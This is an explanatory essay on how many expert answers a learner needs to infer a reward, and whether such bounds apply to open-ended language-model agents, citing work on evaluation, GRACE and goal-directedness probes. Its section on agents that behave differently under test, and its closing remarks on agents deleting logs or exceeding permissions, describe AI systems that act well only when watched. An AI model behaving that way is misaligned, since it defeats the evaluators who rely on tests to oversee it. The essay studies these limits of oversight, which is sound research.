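With several experts, the number of answers needed depends on which ones the learner asks. For the 2²⁰ rewards in the earlier example, the minimum was 38 yes/no answers from an expert who is right 90% of the time and about 690 from one who is right 60% of the time, so one answer from the first is worth about 18 from the second. If the learner alternates between them, the minimum is about 71 answers. When experts disagree, the learner should weight each answer by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the expert is right. With these weights, it takes six agreeing answers from experts who are right 60% of the time to outweigh one opposing answer from an expert who is right 90% of the time.

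The best expert for finding out which option is better may make too few mistakes to be good for measuring how much better that option is. The table shows roughly how many answers a learner who knows β needs under the logistic rule to measure a score difference of 1 with a standard error of 0.1.

| Expert's β | Names the better option | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% of the time | 10,100 |
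| 1 | 73% | 509 |
| 2 | 88% | 238 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 602 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

If the learner doesn't know how reliable the experts are, it can test them on questions whose answers it knows. By Hoeffding's inequality, 67 questions per expert are enough to tell one who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, with 95% confidence. Without such questions, it can compare the experts with each other. Suppose three experts make independent mistakes and are right 90%, 90% and 60% of the time. The first two agree on 82% of questions, and each agrees with the third on 58%. The only other experts who would agree at these rates are ones who are right 10%, 10% and 40% of the time. To rule them out, the learner has to assume, as with the minimiser, that experts are usually right. If the experts share a misconception, their agreement makes them look more reliable than they are.

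### A class that lacks the true reward

Even a perfectly reliable expert can mislead a learner whose class of rewards is too narrow. In the earlier price example, the learner assumes that the expert does a chore for any payment of at least *t* coins, where *t* is between 1 and 1,024. The expert might instead accept only payments of 300 to 600 coins and refuse larger offers as suspicious.

The learner offers 512 coins, and the expert accepts. The expert then refuses 256, accepts 384 and 320, refuses 288, accepts 304, refuses 296, accepts 300, and refuses 298 and 299. Only *t* = 300 fits all ten answers, so the learner is certain of it, but wrongly predicts that the expert will accept any of the 423 offers from 601 to 1,023. Repeating the ten offers would not reveal the error.

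The result is a worse approximation than the candidate *t* = 1,024, which predicts that the expert refuses every offer and is wrong about only 301 offers. An agnostic method, like the one in the section on counting hypotheses, is designed to find the best candidate in the class, but it can't find a reward outside the class.

The learner can check its conclusion on new questions. Five random offers would reveal the problem about 93% of the time. If the expert's answers differed from the prediction on only 1% of offers, the learner would need about 300 checks for a 95% chance of noticing. The learner could instead widen the class to include every possible range of acceptable payments, but the range might be one coin wide, so the worst case would rise from 10 questions to about 1,000.

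Allowing for noise in the expert's answers can hide a wrong assumption about the expert or the class of rewards. Suppose a learner has two candidate rewards and believes that the expert gives the answer matching the true one 80% of the time. It asks the same question 100 times, and the expert gives the answer matching the first candidate 55 times and the other answer 45 times. Each answer multiplies the odds by 4 in favor of the candidate it matches, so the ten extra answers make the first candidate about a million times more likely than the second. But if either candidate were true and the expert behaved as assumed, the split would be about 80 to 20. The odds only compare the two candidates and don't measure whether either is right.

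### Agents that behave differently under test

A class can also be too narrow because it contains only agents that treat tests like any other situation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies what an evaluator can learn about an AI system that might recognise a test. Each hypothesis describes how the system would behave in every possible interaction. The theorem has three assumptions:

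1. The evaluator sees behaviour only in a finite set of interactions.
2. The hypotheses include systems whose behaviour can depend on signs of being tested.
3. Two different hypotheses agree in all the tested interactions and differ somewhere else.

Under these assumptions, the tests can't show which of the two hypotheses is true, even if they are repeated. The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the system's moves. The evaluator follows the same rule under both hypotheses, and the system's moves are equally likely under both, so each record has the same probability either way.

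The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption. When the coin is always on cell 5, the coin reward and the right-end reward satisfy that assumption even if the system is unaware of being tested. The second assumption matters because it makes the third plausible even when the evaluator tries to cover every kind of situation. An evaluator can separate two fixed rewards by moving the coin, but a system that recognises each new corridor as a test can keep behaving as the evaluator hopes.

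Santos-Grueiro stresses that the result is conditional on one fixed set of tests. A different set may separate the two hypotheses, and so may knowledge that limits how the system can behave outside the tests. In an example gridworld, a system crosses a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the real ones do. One hypothetical system always crosses safely, while another takes a dangerous shortcut when guardrails are scarce. They behave identically in every test, but a test layout without guardrails would distinguish them.

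A second result limits how differently a system can behave in tests and in real use if it has little information about which one it is in. Suppose the two are equally common, and let *I* be the information, in nats, that the system's observations give about which one it is in. The probability of any action can differ between tests and real use by at most √(2*I*). If a signal lets the system guess correctly 55% of the time, *I* is about 0.005 and the limit is 10 percentage points. If it lets the system guess correctly 75% of the time, the limit is about 51 points.

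A small average difference can still include serious failures. If 1% of real situations contain a detail that never appears in a test, *I* is only about 0.0035. A system could behave perfectly in every test and still cause harm whenever that detail appeared.

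## Whether the bounds carry over to open-ended language-model agents

Most of the theorems so far apply to environments where a researcher can list every state. In a language-model agent, a language model receives an instruction in ordinary words and then chooses one step after another, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending a message. The agent is open-ended if nobody can list the situations it will meet. Such an agent can be the learner, which tries to infer what a user wants, or the expert, whose behaviour its developers watch to infer what it is pursuing.

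The bounds suggest a hopeful argument for both cases:

1. L bits are enough to write down any candidate reward, and the true reward is one of the candidates.
2. At every stage, some available environment splits the remaining candidates about evenly.
3. The learner can find that environment.
4. The expert's answer there is cheap and informative.

If these premises hold, about L answers are enough, because each one removes about half of the remaining candidates. All of the premises hold in the price example, but any of them can fail with language-model agents.

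### How many bits a reward takes

If every candidate is a program of 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ candidates, and halving them until one is left takes only 1,000 correct yes/no answers. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the minimum rises to about 1,900.

But 1,000 bits is only about 125 characters of text. The sentence "Finish the task without doing anything the user would object to" takes about 500 bits, but its meaning depends on who interprets it. If the learner uses a language model to score behaviour against such sentences, each candidate reward is defined by how the model interprets a sentence. If the expert means something slightly different by "object to", the expert's reward is outside the class.

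The learner could instead use a reward with many adjustable weights. Villin and colleagues suggest extending their method to neural networks by learning one weight for each feature in the last hidden layer. In a language model, that layer might have 4,096 features. If the environments can reveal all 4,096 weights, the main term in their bound contains 4,096², or about 17 million. If β = 1, the dynamics are deterministic, and we ignore constants and logarithms, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 takes about 168 million runs.

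That many runs would be enough, but a learner might need fewer. The lower bound for a single environment grows linearly with the number of weights, not with its square, which gives about 41,000 runs under the same simplifications. The theorem covers only exactly linear rewards and environments small enough to tabulate, so neither figure is a forecast for a real agent. If the available environments reveal only 20 directions, the upper bound falls from 17 million runs to 400, but the learner risks a transfer bias in any new environment that depends on the other directions.

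### Environments that split the candidates

A learner cannot halve the set of candidate goals with each environment if one environment can test only a small share of them, and such goals are easy to imagine in a language-model agent. Suppose an agent behaves well except when it meets one particular detail out of about a million (2²⁰), and each test environment has room for 100 details. Finding the detail can take about 10,500 environments, while halving would take 20. Text can hold more details than a maze, so halving might be possible if the detail is a company name, since one very long document might mention half a million of them. But if the detail is a whole situation, such as being alone in charge of a payment system, no environment can contain half a million of them.

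The environments may also fail to test some part of the reward. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes a growing number of startups that build training environments for software engineering, computer use, mathematics and finance. If, for example, none of these environments gives the agent a chance to read someone's private messages, its behaviour in them is little evidence of whether it would do so.

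Even knowing the reward may not be enough to predict an agent. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an observer who knows the reward but not the agent's beliefs about the world. In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B to help as many patients as possible. It has correct beliefs about what both treatments do in its training population, where 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. B helps all of those patients, while A helps half. Each treatment helps a third of the other patients.

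Suppose every patient now starts taking another drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Nobody has seen what either treatment does for the other 60% once their blood pressure is healthy, and those patients may differ in other ways, so B isn't necessarily the better choice. The system might believe that A would help all of them and B none. It would then expect A to help 80% of all patients and B 40%, and would choose A. If it believed the opposite about these patients, it would choose B. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, so B's expected advantage could be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8.

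The uncertainty shrinks if the new situation was common in the old data. If the share of training patients with healthy blood pressure had been above two thirds, with the same success rates, B would have the advantage whatever the system believed about the other patients. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the system in more environments also tightens the limits, provided its beliefs are correct there too. But an observer who knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, cannot rule out any decision.

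The limits loosen if the system pursues a proxy, a goal that only correlates with the reward the observer sees. If the system's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time when a patient visibly improves, the guaranteed minimum for B's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the reward, the minimum is −1 and the behaviour is no help. For an agent with its own picture of the world, the L bits therefore have to describe its beliefs as well as its reward.

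### Finding the right question

Generalized binary search counts, for every available question, how many candidates would give each answer. Counting 10³⁰¹ candidates is impossible, but a random sample of 1,000 surviving candidates would be enough, because it estimates the share giving each answer to within about 3 percentage points. After 100 answers, though, only about one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the original candidates survives, so the learner can't realistically find survivors by writing programs at random.

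A cleverer algorithm doesn't always exist, even when very few questions are enough. Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, prove this for a learner that tries actions and sees the exact reward of each. There is no expert in this setting, so the result applies to inverse reinforcement learning only by analogy. They build the rewards around a logic puzzle, a formula with *n* variables that are each true or false. Solving it means finding a setting of the variables that makes the formula true. The learner has three kinds of action:

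- One special action returns a number whose digits spell out the formula.
- Each of the 2ⁿ possible settings has its own action. The first setting that solves the puzzle can return a number that gives the location of a prize, and all the others return 0.
- Another 2ⁿ actions are possible locations of the prize, which is worth 1.

If the puzzle has no solution, or if the solution returns 0, there is no prize and the special action is best. A learner with unlimited computing power needs only two queries, because it can read the formula, solve the puzzle, and try the solution to learn where the prize is. But solving such puzzles is NP-complete. Brukhim and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find the best action in time polynomial in *n* unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt this. A learner can skip the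 puzzle and try the prize locations one at a time, but with *n* = 50 there are about 10¹⁵ of them.

Choosing what to ask is the only computationally hard step of the inference. One algorithm can find a reward function that fits the observations in about *n*² steps, and another can find the best action for a known reward function about as fast. With substantial noise in the rewards, the number of queries needed rises to about *n*², but the learner still can't choose them in polynomial time unless RP = NP.

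This result shows that a proof that L questions are enough doesn't guarantee that a learner can find them in a reasonable time. But it is a worst-case result about a contrived class, and existing programs solve many large logic puzzles quickly. It doesn't show that the most informative questions are this hard to find for realistic rewards.

Brukhim and colleagues also prove that no dimension of the usual kind, including the eluder dimension, determines the number of queries in this setting. If one adds to any class an action whose reward encodes which of the other actions is best, two queries are enough, but the dimension is as large as before. This is possible because an exact number can carry unlimited information. They also give a class where one exact query is enough, but no finite number of queries is enough if there is any noise. The counting bound for yes/no answers still holds.

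### Reward programs from eight demonstrations

A language model doesn't write programs at random, so it may be able to find some of the few that fit. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use one to search for reward functions written in Python:

1. The model reads some expert runs and writes a first set of reward functions.
2. The algorithm scores each function by how well it gives high values to the expert's states and low values to states from random runs.
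3. The model sees a function together with states that it valued wrongly, and writes a corrected version. The algorithm keeps the best functions and repeats this step.
4. In some tasks, the algorithm also trains an agent on the best function and adds the agent's runs to the examples that should get low values.

In BabyAI, a set of small maze tasks, eight expert runs per task were enough for GRACE to find functions that perfectly separated expert states from the others, even in runs the search had not used. The table shows agents' success rates after training on the true reward, on the GRACE functions, and with GAIL, an older method that trains a neural network to recognise expert behaviour.

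| Task | True reward | GRACE, 8 expert runs | GAIL, 2,000 expert runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Place an object between others | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Open the matching door | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Many tasks with one reward function | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

An agent trained on the true reward scores just as low at placing an object, so the training method is probably the problem there. For the matching door, the function separates the recorded states perfectly but trains a much worse agent than the true reward does. The function may be wrong about unrecorded states, or give the agent too little guidance on the way to the goal. Sapora and colleagues found the second problem in the task with two doors, and solved it by having the model add intermediate rewards.

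Separating expert states from other states is much easier than identifying the reward. In the corridor with the coin on cell 5, a function that rewards the coin and a function that rewards the right end would both separate the states perfectly. In an experiment with phone apps, the expert runs came from the Clock app and the negative examples from other apps, so a function that only recognised the Clock app would separate most of them.

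Still, eight demonstrations is very few, and Sapora and colleagues credit the language model's prior knowledge. If the model writes the right function once in 1,000 attempts, the demonstrations only have to supply about 10 bits. The L in the hopeful argument should therefore measure how unlikely the learner is to propose the reward, not the length of the program. A language model is likely to propose a reward for opening a door. But the prior helps least when developers worry that an agent has picked up a strange goal, because the model would rarely write the reward for it.

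The search also takes a lot of computation, about 2,000 calls to the language model per task in simulated robot tasks. The search worked less well on a humanoid robot, perhaps because the model had trouble interpreting the long lists of numbers that describe the robot's state.

### What an answer costs

The human time per answer varies widely. In *TimeWarp* (2026), annotators took just under two minutes per goal to demonstrate short web tasks, and 27 seconds when they only corrected a plan that a model then carried out. Judging what an agent has done can take longer. *MAADBench* (2026) cites a dataset for which annotators spent 84.3 hours labelling 184 agent runs, about 27.5 minutes each.

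The best figure for research tasks comes from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR studied a project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model faster. Interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates both gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup. METR calls the figure very uncertain.

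| Answer | Time for one | Time for 1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of a short web task, in *TimeWarp* | 1 minute 57 seconds | 62 hours |
| Label for a recorded agent run, in *MAADBench* | 27.5 minutes | 870 hours |
| A 1% speedup in a research project, from The Decoder | 16 hours | 30,400 hours |

At the $150 an hour that METR assumes, the last row costs more than $4.5 million. Demonstrations of the longest tasks would cost even more. In April 2026, METR published evidence that AI systems can already do some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. If each demonstration took two weeks, 1,900 of them would take about 76 years of full-time work.

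Records of people doing such tasks are also unrepresentative. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR as saying that very few of its tasks punish single mistakes, partly because this makes human attempts cheaper to collect. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that most human attempts had an effective time limit of eight hours and that people could drop tasks they were making no progress on. Such records would therefore contain little evidence of how people behave when a long task goes badly.

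A long demonstration can make up for its cost by revealing more about the reward. If each 16-hour demonstration provided 20 bits, 50 of them would supply 1,000 bits for about $125,000. But most steps in a long task are the same under every plausible reward, as with the coin on cell 5. An engineer who wants to help the company and one who wants a promotion will probably fix the same bug in the same way. According to METR's interviews, most of the time went into ideas that didn't work. Those hours reveal what the researchers believed would work, but they are only weak evidence of what the researchers wanted.

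Comparisons are another option. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes GDPval, a test with more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, in which experts choose between a model's work and another expert's. Choosing is presumably faster than doing the work, but someone still has to produce the human version, which takes several hours for many of the tasks.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) suggests that saving money by letting a language model answer in the expert's place is risky when the question is which goal to choose. Most of the models it tested preferred easier goals than people did and repeated their previous choice more often. Even Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in experiments, matched people's goal choices poorly.

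### Whether the agent has one reward

Answers are much cheaper when the agent is the expert. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that on tasks current models complete about half the time, they cost roughly 3% as much as a person. At that rate, a task that costs $2,500 when a person does it would cost about $75 with a model, and 1,900 runs would cost about $140,000. Developers can also restart the agent and change its surroundings. But the bounds apply only if the agent's behaviour follows some reward in a way that the learner can model.

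Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, doubt that Amin and Singh's result carries over to language-model agents. The result requires an agent that sees the whole state, maximises its reward and generalises perfectly to new environments, and they consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for language-model agents. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, which had to reach a goal square in grids described in text.

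In some ways the model behaved like a noisy expert with a single goal. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it collected the key and reached the goal in every run.

The results changed when the key had no use. With the door removed, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and one of them contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71% against 76%).

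A learner that assumes a noisy expert would probably conclude that keys have a small positive reward. Arghal and colleagues instead suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't fully suppress the association when its instructions make the key irrelevant. Behaviour in these grids fits either explanation. Placing the key at increasing distances from the path might help, because a model with a fixed reward for keys should pick them up less often as the detour gets longer. But a bias could also weaken with distance, so this test would not settle which explanation is right.

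Arghal and colleagues also trained a small classifier, or probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations, and it labelled about 70% of the squares correctly. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58% were right in the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore be mistakes about where things are, the same difficulty that Bellot and colleagues describe. The evidence is modest, though. Over all moves, the model's choices fit the real grid slightly better (about 87%) than the reconstructed one (about 83%). Changing the activations in a single layer also didn't change the model's behaviour, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses the information the probe reads to choose its moves.

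*IR³* (2026) tries to recover the reward that a language model learned during training with human feedback. It assumes that training multiplies the probability of each response by e raised to the response's reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. As with the entropy-regularised expert, differences in reward can therefore be calculated from how much each probability changes. *IR³* estimates these differences by training a network to pick out the trained model's response among several that the model gave before this training.

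This recovers differences between responses to the same prompt, but the rescaling leaves an unknown constant for each prompt. The paper acknowledges that several rewards can lead to the same policy. Its reconstructed reward may still help developers notice that training has encouraged a bad habit. But it describes how the model's responses changed on the sampled prompts, and the model could pursue something different elsewhere.

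### Behaving well on likely tasks

An agent can behave well on the tasks it is likely to get even if no one has identified its reward function. This is consistent with the mistake bounds, since a learner can stop making mistakes while parts of its estimate are still wrong. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that rewards transfer to new environments without full identification if the transition matrices (tables of next-state probabilities) are linearly independent across the training environments. In the medical example, the situations that were common in training were the easiest to predict.

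The number of checks needed to test an agent on likely tasks doesn't depend on L. As with the random offers in the price example, if an agent handles 300 randomly drawn tasks well, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails on at most 1% of such tasks, whether its reward takes 20 bits to write down or a million.

Learning a reward from random tasks is more expensive. Suppose the learner accepts any 1,000-bit candidate that fits the expert's correct answers on *m* random tasks. A standard bound guarantees a failure rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence, if *m* is at least

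(1,000 ln 2 + ln 20) / 0.01,

or about 69,600. That is far more than the 1,000 correct answers in the hopeful argument. In return, the learner doesn't need environments that split the candidates evenly, or a way to find them. The bound is also only an upper bound, and a learner whose prior favours the right reward should need much less, as the GRACE results suggest.

The weakness of this approach is that a failure rate counts all tasks equally. If one task in a million gives the agent a chance to do serious damage, 300 random tasks will almost certainly not include one. Developers would need about 3 million tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The check also assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not someone is checking.

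Developers can partly solve this by building rare situations deliberately and asking narrower questions about them, such as how large a gain would lead the agent to delete a log or exceed its permissions. If ten such thresholds matter and the agent's answers are reliable, binary search can measure each one to within 1/128 of its range with seven answers, or 70 in total. But the developers would have to know in advance which ten thresholds to measure.
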